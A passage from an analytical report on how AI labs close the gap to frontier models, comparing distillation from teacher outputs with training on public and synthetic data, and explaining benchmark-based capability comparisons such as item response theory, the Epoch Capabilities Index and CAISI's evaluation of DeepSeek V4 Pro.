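A similar experiment supports the 920-example result. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Training took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips and raised the AIME score from 26.7% to 50.0%, compared with 60.0% for the teacher. Forcing the student to keep reasoning whenever it would have stopped raised its score to 56.7%, but this further gain came from how the model was run rather than from the teacher.

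The figure of 1,000 understates how much the researchers took from Gemini. They first collected its solutions to about 59,000 questions, then selected 1,000 for quality, difficulty and variety. A random 1,000 worked much less well. Their paper also lists other students of the same size, which makes it possible to compare teachers and amounts of data:

| Teacher, with its own AIME score | Examples | Student's AIME 2024 | Student's GPQA Diamond |
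|---|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct) | 0 | 26.7 | 49.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (60.0) | 1,000, random | 36.7 | 52.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (60.0) | 1,000, selected | 50.0 | 57.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (60.0) | 59,000 | 53.3 | 58.1 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview (50.0) | 17,000 | 43.3 | 56.8 |
| R1 (79.8) | 17,000 | 63.3 | 58.1 |
| R1 (79.8) | 800,000 | 72.6 | 62.1 |

No student reached its teacher's level on AIME. Of two students trained on 17,000 examples each, the one taught by R1 scored 20 points higher than the one taught by the weaker QwQ-32B-Preview. Different teams built them, so the gap may not be due entirely to the teacher. Training on all 59,000 examples instead of a selected 1,000 produced one more correct answer on a 30-problem exam, which is well within the noise.

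Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that the student could already reason, because its pretraining on trillions of tokens probably included a lot of reasoning, and that the 1,000 examples merely activated this ability. Only 53.6% of the selected solutions were correct, which fits this idea. So many wrong answers should have hurt a student that was learning mathematics from Gemini, but they would matter much less if it was learning to work at length and check itself. On this view, a lab trying to catch up that has a good base model can improve quickly with a teacher, but might improve about as much through its own reinforcement learning or with any other source of long worked solutions.

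In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) studied the training data more systematically, with over 1,000 controlled experiments. In most of them, they fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 31,600 examples, changing one step of the data preparation at a time. The source of the questions mattered a great deal. Models trained on the best source of coding questions averaged 17 points higher across all the tests than those trained on the worst. Asking the teacher the same question up to 16 times worked about as well as finding new questions. Removing wrong answers did not significantly improve scores, which agrees with the s1 results.

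QwQ-32B was the best teacher, even though R1 scores 23 points higher on JEEBench, a set of science and mathematics problems. Students of QwQ-32B averaged about 2 points more than students of R1 when the researchers varied the teacher for code, and 2.6 points more when they varied it for mathematics. This is consistent with the capacity gap, given how small the student was, but the experiment doesn't establish the cause. Being weaker doesn't by itself make a model a better teacher, since students of Microsoft's smaller Phi-4-reasoning-plus did far worse than either group.

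The best recipe, scaled up to 1.2 million examples from QwQ-32B, produced OpenThinker3-7B. It scored 53% on AIME 2025 and 54% on GPQA, compared with 38% and 33% for DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student of R1. The GPQA gain is uncertain because Guha and colleagues measured 33.2% for DeepSeek's student, whereas DeepSeek reported 49.1%. If DeepSeek's figure is right, most of the roughly 20-point gain disappears. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge, OpenThinker3-7B scored 10%, slightly below the 12% for DeepSeek's student.

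These results are in some tension with s1. Over four successive versions of the small student, the training set grew from 17,000 examples to 1.2 million and the AIME 2024 score rose from 14% to 69%. The recipe also improved, but scores rose steadily with the amount of data in the controlled runs too. The s1 student gained almost nothing from examples beyond the first 1,000. Its base model was more than four times larger and presumably had more latent ability for training to bring out, and its teacher, Gemini, scored 60% itself, which left the student little room to improve. I would read "1,000 examples are enough" narrowly, as a claim that they can bring a strong base model most of the way to a moderately strong teacher's level on competition mathematics. DeepSeek's student, trained on 800,000 samples, scored 9 points higher than the R1 student trained on 17,000.

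### When the reasoning is hidden

All of these students saw their teacher's complete reasoning, which the leading companies no longer show. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) tested what a student can learn from the text that commercial models do return. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, on outputs from three such models and compared it with a version trained only on questions and final answers. The scores are percentages on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and MATH, a harder set.

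| What the student trained on | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.76 | 1.01 |
| Questions and final answers | 3.43 | 11.25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash outputs | 51.75 | 12.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 outputs | 53.57 | 16.33 |
| GPT-5.4 mini outputs | 54.78 | 14.83 |

The researchers call these outputs traces, but elsewhere describe them as summaries. They report that a student learns less from summaries than from full reasoning, but generally more than from bare answers. On easy problems the summaries made a very large difference. On MATH they raised scores only 1 to 5 points above those from bare answers, so hiding the reasoning seems to reduce a student's performance most on hard problems.

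The GSM8K gain probably overstates what the student learned from its teachers. The untuned model's score of below 1% on grade-school arithmetic suggests that it often failed to put its answer in the expected format. A student trained on bare answers learns to reply without working through the problem, which is a handicap for a small model. Training a fourth group on GSM8K's own human-written solutions would show how much of the gain came from training on worked steps, regardless of who wrote them.

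Agents leave more to learn from, because their actions are visible even when their reasoning isn't. When an agent handles a customer's complaint, for example, a log records each step, such as looking up the order and issuing the refund. Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, trained students on such logs in two simulated settings, with 15,885 successful runs from customer service for a shop and 1,986 from travel planning. The same model served as both teacher and student, but it saw hints drawn from a successful run only when acting as teacher. Training also rewarded it for completing tasks.

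This method beat the usual sequence of fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, even when that sequence had access to the full reasoning. The result held for three student models from two families. However, the teacher was an open DeepSeek model whose reasoning the researchers had set aside for the experiment, so they did not test a closed frontier model. The student also practised in a simulator that could detect whether it had succeeded. It learned what a good run looked like from the teacher's actions and developed the reasoning through its own reinforcement learning, so this is as much an example of a follower's own training as of distillation.

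### Distillation from the teacher's probabilities

A company that distills its own model can use the model's token probabilities as well as its text, from the start of pretraining. In *Distilled Pretraining*, Goyal, Lopez-Paz and Ahuja (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter teacher on a trillion tokens, then trained 1-billion-parameter students on the same text with and without the teacher's probabilities. The distilled students generally did better on standard tests, even though they had already seen all the text the teacher had.

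Distillation helped most when students could try a problem several times. In a separate comparison, with Llama-3.1-8B as the teacher and 125 billion tokens of training, the distilled student and one pretrained in the ordinary way did about equally well on GSM8K with one attempt. With 16 attempts, the distilled student solved 27% of the problems at least once and the ordinary student solved 23%. Ordinary pretraining needed twice the data to match the distilled student's result.

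Two models can score the same with one attempt per problem but differently with 16 if one gives more varied answers. Suppose a test has two problems. A model that always solves one and never the other scores 50% however many attempts it gets. A model that solves each problem half the time also averages 50% on a single attempt, but is almost certain to solve both within 16. This variety is useful to a developer who plans to use reinforcement learning afterwards, because it can only reinforce successes that the model sometimes produces.

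As the training data grew, the distilled student lost its advantage in learning from context, the ability to use information in the prompt. At a trillion tokens, the distilled student was worse than the ordinary student at finding a fact in a long document and at answering from a passage that contradicts common knowledge. Goyal and colleagues explain that the teacher's probabilities are useful when many next words are reasonable, as after "I work at", because the student can learn about all of them at once. When the student should copy a name from earlier in the text, only one word is correct and the text already supplies it, so an imperfect teacher adds noise by giving some probability to wrong words.

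These findings conflict less than they seem to with the distillation scaling law. Under that law, ordinary training catches up with distillation once it has enough compute or data, whereas Goyal and colleagues hold the data fixed. They argue that good text will run short before compute does, and that a company can store a teacher's probabilities while training it. An outside follower has only text, so the measured benefit mostly indicates what it misses without those probabilities.

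### Training on the student's own attempts

Fine-tuning on stored text has a weakness that grows with the length of the answer. During training, the student predicts each token after a passage that the teacher wrote, but when it works alone, it continues from its own writing, including its mistakes. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) calls this problem exposure bias. Suppose that at each token the student has a 0.1% chance of writing something unlike anything in the teacher's text. The chance that it has not yet done so after 1,000 tokens is $0.999^{1000}$, or 37%, and R1 used almost 8,800 thinking tokens on an average problem from the 2024 mathematics competitions. The teacher's traces contain some of its own errors and recoveries, which may be why training on stored text works as well as it does, but they don't contain the student's errors.

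On-policy distillation avoids this by having the student write the answer and the teacher grade it. *Open-MOPD* (2026) identifies this as the key difference from fine-tuning on stored text: the training examples change along with the student. In the form that *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) uses, the core of the grade for each token is

$$r_t = \ln \frac{q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

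where $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the token the student wrote, and $q$ and $p_\theta$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities as before. If the student gave a token 50% and the teacher gives it 5%, the grade is $\ln 0.1 = -2.3$, and training makes the token less likely. If the student gave it 30% and the teacher gives it 90%, the grade is $+1.1$. Averaged over the student's own writing, $r_t$ is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence with its sign changed, so a higher grade means a closer match. MiMo-V2-Flash, a model from Xiaomi, adds a reward for the outcome of the whole attempt.

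Reinforcement learning also uses the student's attempts, but it typically gives one score to a whole attempt, which may be thousands of tokens long, whereas a teacher gives feedback on every token. In its account of Alibaba's Qwen3, Hugging Face says that on-policy distillation produced better small models than reinforcement learning in about a tenth of the computing time. On-policy distillation doesn't work with stored text, because it needs the teacher's probabilities for sentences the student has just written. A follower can get these from an open-weight model but not from a closed reasoning model.

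In 2026 on-policy distillation became a standard way to merge a company's own specialist models. In multi-teacher on-policy distillation, each specialist grades the same student on prompts from its own field. *MOPD-Router* (2026) lists GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 among the models made this way. Solar Open 2 had twelve specialists of 250 billion parameters each. Hugging Face notes that the teachers are usually the same size as the student and come from the same base model, so they are better than the student in their own fields but not much better overall.

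The results are good but uneven. On mathematics and coding, MiMo-V2-Flash matched or exceeded its strongest teacher in most domains. *No Pain, More Gain* (2026) found that a student came close to its finance teacher but recovered much less of the ability of its medicine and tool-use teachers. Starting the student from a blend of the teachers' weights helped considerably, but this is impossible for anyone who has only a rival's text. It is uncertain how much of the success comes from the student writing its own answers. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites a comparison in which carefully tuned training on stored outputs did just as well, and merging the specialists' weights achieved most of the gain.

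### From small students to frontier models

Nobody has published an experiment in which an outsider distills a whole frontier model into a student of similar size. The largest student of R1 had 70 billion parameters, about a tenth as many as R1. The 250-billion-parameter models behind Solar Open 2 are much bigger, but the developer owned both the teachers and the student. A student near the frontier would probably need fewer examples to pick up a skill, but it would also have less left to learn.

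The tests are also narrow. Mathematics, code and multiple-choice science are convenient to test because a program can check the answers, but reasoning traces also help most in these subjects. A follower that wants to match a frontier model needs its breadth of knowledge and its reliability on long jobs, and the only agent tests here used simulated shops and travel agencies. The broader comparisons, from Natural Questions in 2023 to the text tasks on which R1's students got worse, give reason to expect smaller gains outside these subjects.

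Most of these students start from Qwen2.5, whose pretraining text may already have included other models' solutions, so even the comparisons without a teacher may reflect some learning from other models. Such exposure would make the untuned model look better and later distillation look less useful. It could also explain why so few examples are enough.

A direct test would develop two copies of one frontier-sized base model with equal compute and staff, one using a rival's outputs and the other only its own, and record how long each took to reach the rival's level on a wide range of new tasks. Existing experiments report scores after a fixed amount of training, which can rarely be converted into the saving $d$ in the lag formula. The closest result is the twofold saving in data from distilled pretraining, but it applies to a 1-billion-parameter student with 16 attempts at each problem and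 full access to its teacher's probabilities. Those conditions are very different from those of a company trying to catch up with GPT-6 Astra through an API.

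## Experiments with models trained on public or synthetic data

### Fully open models

A developer that uses none of its target's outputs has to get the same abilities from human text, from text that other models wrote, or from its own model's practice. Fully open models give the clearest view of how far this can go, because their developers publish the training data and code as well as the weights. According to Ettinger and colleagues, the strongest fully open reasoning model in December 2025 was Olmo 3.1 Think, which is Olmo 3 Think after another 21 days of reinforcement learning on 224 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, the original training cost about $2.75 million and the extension about $0.2 million. They compared it with other 32-billion-parameter models, with these results in percent:

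| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA | MMLU | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 Instruct (March 2025) | 4.6 | 0.9 | 36.4 | 77.1 | 37.2 |
| Olmo 3.1 Think (December 2025) | 80.6 | 78.1 | 57.5 | 86.4 | 30.9 |
| DeepSeek's Qwen student of R1 | 70.3 | 56.3 | 61.8 | 88.0 | 26.7 |
| Qwen 3 | 80.8 | 70.9 | 67.3 | 88.8 | 30.7 |

MMLU is a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects, and PopQA asks for short facts, many of them obscure.

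*OLMo 2 32B*, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), reports that the model was trained on up to six trillion tokens. The newer Olmo 3.1 is the same size and was trained on about as many, so extra pretraining compute can't explain its much higher AIME score. Better data and reasoning-focused training produced that improvement in nine months, while recall of obscure facts got worse. Qwen 3 was trained on about six times as many tokens. Olmo 3.1 equalled or beat it in competition mathematics but scored 10 points lower on GPQA, where knowledge matters more.

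The frontier was well ahead of both. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, scored 99.8% on AIME 2025 and 91.3% on GPQA Diamond. The two GPQA scores may come from different subsets of the questions, but that could hardly explain a 34-point gap.

Olmo 3.1 also learned partly from teacher models, because its training data included other models' reasoning traces. Ai2 built a variant called Olmo 3 RL-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to the 7-billion-parameter base model. This skipped the fine-tuning, but the base model's mid-training data already included reasoning traces.

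Qin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DAVINCI-LLM*, relied much more on model-written text. They trained a 3-billion-parameter base model on 8 trillion tokens, which takes about $1.5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. The model averaged 51.7 over 19 tests, the same as the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model, which took roughly $2.5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. It scored 62.8 on MATH against Olmo's 39.6, but did slightly worse on general-knowledge tests. Its MATH score was only 22.0 before the last 2 trillion tokens of training, half of which were model-written questions and answers.

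The synthetic data came mainly from Alibaba's Qwen3 and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS, both far stronger than the model being trained. The FLOP figure excludes the compute used to run them. A developer trying to catch up could use this method without a closed target model's outputs, but would still depend on models built by others.

### What filtering the web buys

Web data is full of menus, spam and duplicate pages, so developers discard much of it before training. Microsoft AI describes the usual sequence for MAI-Thinking-1. Software first extracts the main text from each page, and rules remove unwanted kinds of content. Deduplication then deletes exact copies, near-copies that are at least 80% similar, and pages a site generated from a common template. An embedding model, which turns a document into a list of numbers that reflect its meaning, finds documents that cover the same material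 in different words. Finally, classifiers score the remaining text for topic, quality and educational value, and the developer decides how often to sample each category.

Code made up 55% of the training tokens in Microsoft's final mixture, and general web text made up 15%. Microsoft had 8.1 trillion tokens of web text and used little more than half of them. It had only 0.3 trillion tokens of good mathematics, which it repeated about five times. Good mathematics is therefore much scarcer than general web text, which is one reason to have models write more mathematics.

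The measured gain from more sophisticated filtering is small. Qin and colleagues trained on 500 billion tokens with two versions of the code data. They filtered one version with rules alone. For the other, they also had GPT-OSS-120B score each file and removed the low scorers. The average over all tests rose from 46.7 to 46.9. The largest gain, from 42.4 to 45.8, was on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. MBPP has 500 test problems, so a difference of that size could easily be chance. The comparison measures only what a model adds to rule-based filtering of code, not the value of the rules. Microsoft AI says that careful deduplication consistently improved both the base models and their later reasoning, but doesn't say by how much.

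Results from small experiments can also fail to hold at larger scale. Microsoft AI compared a data mixture heavy in science and mathematics with one heavy in code. In small runs, models trained on the science-heavy mixture predicted held-out science text better. The company then trained two models with 23 billion active parameters (those the model uses for each token) on 20 trillion tokens each. The science-heavy model was ahead at first, but by the end the code-heavy model was better even at science. Microsoft suspects the cause was two science sources with many near-duplicates, which made up 11.8% of the science-heavy mixture and 0.3% of the other.

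By the $6ND$ formula, this one comparison took about $5.5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, nearly four fifths of the compute used to train Microsoft's final base model. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute couldn't run many experiments like that. It also means results from a 3-billion-parameter model, such as those of Qin and colleagues, may not hold for a frontier-sized one.

### Text that models write for pretraining

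Rewriting existing documents is the mildest form of synthetic data. Qin and colleagues had Qwen3-235B pick out the key facts in mathematical web pages, drop the clutter and reorganise the rest at about the original length. They also had models fill in the steps that scientific papers omit because expert readers don't need them. GPT-OSS expanded 215 billion tokens of papers into 290 billion, and Qwen3 expanded them into 440 billion.

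Other methods create new exercises. One dataset used in these experiments began with a few coding tasks, which a model combined or altered to make harder and more varied ones. A second model wrote solutions and a third judged them. For mathematics, developers often take problems with known answers, have a model solve them and keep only the solutions that end in the right answer.

Rewriting documents added 7 points on MATH with the amounts of data and compute held constant, though the effect varied a lot between tests. Model-written questions and answers helped mainly in the subject they covered. This matches what Gudibande and colleagues found when they trained student models on ChatGPT's answers to factual questions. A developer that wants broad ability from synthetic data has to generate it for each subject.

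These experiments don't separate two possible causes of the gain. Clearer text may be easier to learn from, or the rewriting model may be passing on mathematics that the smaller model would otherwise have missed. In the second case, rewriting is distillation during pretraining. Using a rewriting model no stronger than the one being trained would help distinguish the two causes.

Training on too much synthetic text can harm a model. In the extreme case, called model collapse, each generation of models trains only on the previous generation's text, and rare facts and phrasings gradually disappear. Training recipes used in practice keep plenty of human text. Qin and colleagues found no general decline even when questions and answers made up 70% of the last trillion tokens, and the average score rose from 48.6 to 51.7 during that phase.

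Microsoft encountered a milder problem when it trained its model on the model's own earlier reasoning traces. About a million traces were enough to recover the earlier performance. Adding many more brought little benefit and risked narrowing the range of answers the model would try, which would give reinforcement learning less variety to learn from.

### Learning to reason without a teacher's examples

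DeepSeek showed in January 2025 that a model can learn to reason without any examples of reasoning. To make R1-Zero, it applied reinforcement learning directly to the large base model it also used for R1. It prompted the model to think before answering and used programs to check the format and the final answer. According to the *DeepSeek-R1* paper, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, or to 77.9% in a later revision. R1, which was first trained on some worked examples, reached 79.8%.

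R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and often mixed Chinese and English. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning before applying reinforcement learning. Beren, a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, says learning without such examples is less efficient but far from impossible.

The method itself explains why starting examples help. The model makes many attempts at the same problem, and each attempt $i$ gets a reward $R_i$. Training then uses the relative score

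$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R)}{\operatorname{std}(R)}$$

and makes attempts with a positive score more likely. Suppose the model makes 128 attempts and gets 32 right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each right attempt scores $+1.73$ and each wrong one $-0.58$. If all 128 are wrong, every attempt has the same reward and the model learns nothing. A teacher's examples can raise the success rate on hard problems above zero. Microsoft AI dealt with this by training only on problems that its model solved between 10% and 80% of the time.

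Beren argues that it is usually harder to build enough varied tasks that the model can't cheat on, with reliable checkers, than to get the first few successes, and that a teacher's text supplies neither the tasks nor the checkers.

Newer small models can also learn this way. oaoage's *Ai2 の Olmicro* (2026), a Japanese news report, covers a family of fully open base models that Ai2 released in November 2026. Reinforcement learning applied directly to the largest, which has 2.7 billion parameters, raised its MATH-500 score from 37.4% to 77.3%. DeepSeek's early attempts with somewhat larger models had failed on AIME, a harder test. The difference is partly due to the easier test and probably also to better base models.

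MAI-Thinking-1 is the strongest 2026 example of a model learning to reason without a teacher. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes it as trained without distillation from other companies' models. It has 35 billion active parameters out of about a trillion, and its pretraining and mid-training took about $7 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. Microsoft used reinforcement learning to train three specialist models, one for science and mathematics, one for software and tool use, and one for helpfulness and safety, then fine-tuned a single model on their traces. As the reasoning grew longer, foreign words began to appear in it, so Microsoft added a small reward for staying in English.

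The company published these scores in percent, taking the other models' results from their makers:

| Model | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond | SWE-Bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-Thinking-1 | 97.0 | 84.2 | 73.5 | 52.8 | 46.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.6 | 89.9 | 79.6 | – | 59.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.8 | 91.3 | 80.8 | 53.4 | 65.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | – | 92.8 | – | 57.7 | 75.1 |
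| DeepSeek V4 | – | 90.1 | 80.6 | 55.4 | 67.9 |

In the two SWE-Bench tests, a model must fix problems in real software projects, and in Terminal-Bench it must complete tasks through the command line. MAI-Thinking-1 was close to the leaders in competition mathematics and on SWE-Bench Pro, but far behind on Terminal-Bench, for which it had no targeted training. In 1,276 blind comparisons, human raters preferred it to Sonnet 4.6 by 49% to 45%, but preferred Opus 4.6 to it by 52% to 43%.

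Microsoft's model is good evidence that a rich developer can get near the frontier without a teacher's reasoning. It doesn't show that doing so takes no extra time, because Microsoft didn't build a second version with a teacher. DeepSeek V4 did better on all four tests for which both models have scores, though it is larger.

### Why a clean test is hard

Microsoft's training data includes web pages from as late as September 2025, eight months after DeepSeek released R1 and people began posting its reasoning online. Microsoft filtered out AI-written text and excluded Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models and datasets. Beren still doubts that this removed every reasoning trace, because such traces are now all over the internet.

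Even a very good filter could miss enough to matter. Muennighoff and colleagues used 1,000 examples. At 5,000 tokens each, the average for DeepSeek's examples, a set that size would total 5 million tokens, or one six-millionth of Microsoft's 30 trillion. However, their student model was trained on those examples all together at the end of training, and the same examples scattered through a huge corpus would probably have much less effect.

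R1-Zero has the same weakness, since its base model had seen web pages with answers from OpenAI's models. Ettinger and colleagues describe a related problem with experiments on models whose training data is secret. If a model's mid-training data included the test questions, reinforcement learning with meaningless rewards can raise its score as much as reinforcement learning with correct rewards. A large gain from reinforcement learning may therefore come partly from data the base model had already seen.

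Other models can also influence training without contributing any text. Microsoft used a small Alibaba model to find documents with similar meanings, and it uses AI judges to grade some training tasks. If a judge were a rival's model, training on its grades would transfer some of that model's ability.

Outsiders can search Olmo 3's training data, which contains text written by teacher models. They can't check MAI-Thinking-1 in the same way because Microsoft doesn't disclose the full list of datasets. A more convincing experiment would pretrain a large model only on text from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, then apply current reinforcement learning methods. The model would lack information about recent events, but that would hardly affect its mathematical ability.

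### The two routes compared

| | Re-pretraining | Distillation from the target |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | A full pretraining run, plus experiments | Little, if the follower already has a strong base model |
| Data | Trillions of tokens, plus tasks with checkable answers | Thousands to millions of the target's outputs |
| Research effort | The whole recipe | Mostly choosing prompts and filtering outputs |
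| Breadth of ability | As broad as the training data | Best where the outputs are dense |
| Going past the target | Possible | Unlikely without further training of the follower's own |

A well-equipped developer can finish a large pretraining run in weeks. Microsoft used 8,192 Nvidia GB200 chips at about 20% of their theoretical speed. At that rate, $7 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP takes roughly three weeks of uninterrupted computing. A follower with a tenth as many chips would need more than six months. A follower can avoid this wait by distilling into an existing base model, either its own or an open-weight one.

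**Data.** A follower without a teacher model has to find or build its own training tasks. Microsoft started with 102 million proposed code changes on the software-sharing site GitHub and ended with about 266,000 working, checked tasks. Beren notes that Western labs also pay human experts billions of dollars to solve problems and write down their reasoning. Beren argues that Chinese developers could hire experts too, but use other models because doing so is much cheaper. Zyphra itself trains on other models' outputs, so this view is informed but not impartial. If Beren is right, cutting off access to a teacher would raise a follower's costs more than it would limit what the follower could achieve.

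Microsoft went through five major versions of its architecture and trained several thousand small models to choose its data mixture. A follower that distills a target model skips some of this work because the target's answers already reflect its developer's research, but the follower still has to do its own reinforcement learning.

**Breadth.** Zhang and colleagues compared base models with the best models that developers had made from them by post-training. For the same compute, the base models scored close to the best post-trained models on a broad knowledge test, but far below them in mathematics and instruction-following. Post-training therefore seems to add skills much more readily than knowledge. A follower that distills a stronger model into a weak base model can expect good mathematics but patchy knowledge, as with the models distilled from R1.

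Microsoft AI acknowledges that distilled ability is faster to acquire, but argues that it lacks the robustness needed for long runs of reinforcement learning. It gives no comparison to support this, and its own experience is partly evidence against it. When a run collapsed, Microsoft fine-tuned a fresh copy of the base model on traces from the failed run, and reinforcement learning went on improving it. Those traces came from Microsoft's own model, and a rival's might suit the student model less well. But starting from written traces evidently doesn't prevent further progress, so a follower could distill a rival's model and then try to overtake it with its own reinforcement learning.

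## Tests of whether one model matches another

The easiest way to test whether a follower has caught up is to ask people which model's answers they prefer, but this made early imitators of ChatGPT look far better than they were. Developers now mostly compare benchmark scores, which are harder to inflate but depend on much besides the model. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, lists these other factors as the benchmark and its version, the prompt or agent software, the computing budget, the judge who marks the answers and the date of the test. A follower has reached a target's level if the two do about equally well under the same conditions on new tasks that cover the whole range of abilities in question.

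### Ability and difficulty on one scale

Models often take different tests, and 60% on a hard test may mean more than 90% on an easy one. Item response theory (IRT), a method from educational testing, deals with this by estimating the ability of every test-taker and the difficulty of every question together. In its simplest version, the one-parameter model, a model with ability $\theta$ solves a task of difficulty $\delta$ with probability

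$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma(\theta - \delta), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. Here are two models with abilities of 1 and 2:

| Difficulty of the task | Ability 1 | Ability 2 |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 99.3% | 99.8% |
| 0 | 73% | 88% |
| 1 | 50% | 73% |
| 3 | 12% | 27% |

The extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7 on every task, but it raises the success rate by 23 percentage points on the task of difficulty 1 and by only half a point on the easiest one. Two models can therefore look equal on a test that both have nearly mastered, even if one is much more able. *A benchmark is a sensor* describes a trade-off in test design. Questions of similar difficulty separate models sharply, but only near that level of ability. Varying the difficulty widely covers a larger range of ability but makes the result noisier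 at each point.

A program estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit the record of which models solved which tasks. This puts two models on one scale even if they took different tests, as long as enough other models took both tests.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score per model, works with whole benchmarks instead of single questions and gives each benchmark a slope:

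$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

where $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ is the slope. Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates this with two benchmarks of the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI a slope of 0.21. A model that improves from 140 to 150 on the ECI should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, but from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. Without the slopes, the same improvement would look more than twice as large on one test as on the other.

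Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 on a scale that is otherwise arbitrary. Epoch rates a model only if at least four of its benchmark scores are between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% carry little information.

Both versions of IRT assume that one number can describe a model. Ho and colleagues, who developed the method behind the ECI, say this is false and that they assumed it for simplicity. In their fit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-Bench Verified, a coding test, than its overall capability predicted, and several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Two models with the same ECI can thus be good at different things, and Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its own field. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* proposes several scales instead of one.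 It also notes that Epoch AI takes each model's best score on each benchmark, so the index compares models at their best rather than under equal budgets.

### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, in April 2026. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model was about as capable as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI found it about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months old.

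CAISI had committed to its suite in advance, so it could not pick benchmarks after seeing the results. It ran the downloaded weights on its own servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA Diamond to rule out a faulty set-up. Two of the nine benchmarks were held out. One was PortBench, CAISI's own test, in which a model must rewrite a command-line tool in another programming language. The other was the "semi-private" part of ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning that only a few outside parties may have seen. The scores are in percent, apart from the last row:

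| Domain | Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32 | 46 | 71 | 32 |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 74 | 79 | 81 | 73 |
| Software | PortBench | 44 | 60 | 78 | 41 |
| Science | FrontierScience | 74 | 72 | 79 | 74 |
| Science | GPQA Diamond | 90 | 91 | 96 | 87 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 46 | 63 | 79 | – |
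| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 97 | 92 | 100 | 90 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 95 | 96 | 93 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 96 | 94 | 99 | 92 |
| All | Ability, on CAISI's scale | 800 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 1260 ± 28 | 749 ± 46 |

In mathematics and science, DeepSeek was level with Opus 4.6 or slightly ahead. The gap came from three tests. DeepSeek was 17 points behind on ARC-AGI-2, 16 on PortBench and 14 on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of computer-security challenges. CAISI estimated DeepSeek's CTF-Archive-Diamond score from a subset of the tasks.

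Two of these three tests were held out, which fits the suspicion that DeepSeek had tuned its model to public benchmarks. But CTF-Archive-Diamond is public, so leaked or familiar questions can't be the whole explanation. DeepSeek's report included none of the three. DeepSeek could not have run PortBench, but a developer that leaves out its model's weak subjects makes the model look better than it is, even without cheating.

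Part of the difference comes from how the models were run. On SWE-Bench Verified, the makers reported nearly equal scores, 80.6% for DeepSeek V4 and 80.8% for Opus 4.6. With CAISI's agent software and token budget, DeepSeek scored about 7 points lower than its maker had reported and Opus about 2 points lower, leaving a gap of about five points. CAISI says that its scores on this test tend to be low, probably because of the agent software and token budget it uses.

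CAISI's ability scale resembles chess Elo ratings, with 400 points for every tenfold difference in the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek's 199-point deficit to Opus 4.6 means its odds are about a third as high. Yet the largest gap in odds between the two on any benchmark in the table is twofold, on ARC-AGI-2. The gaps look smaller partly because each benchmark score averages over easy and hard tasks. Suppose one model solves an easy task 90% of the time and a hard one 10% of the time, for an average of 50%. A model with a third of the odds on each task solves them 75% and 3.6% of the time, for an average of 39%. The odds calculated from those averages differ by a factor of only 1.5. CAISI's ability estimates also used seven benchmarks that the table leaves out.

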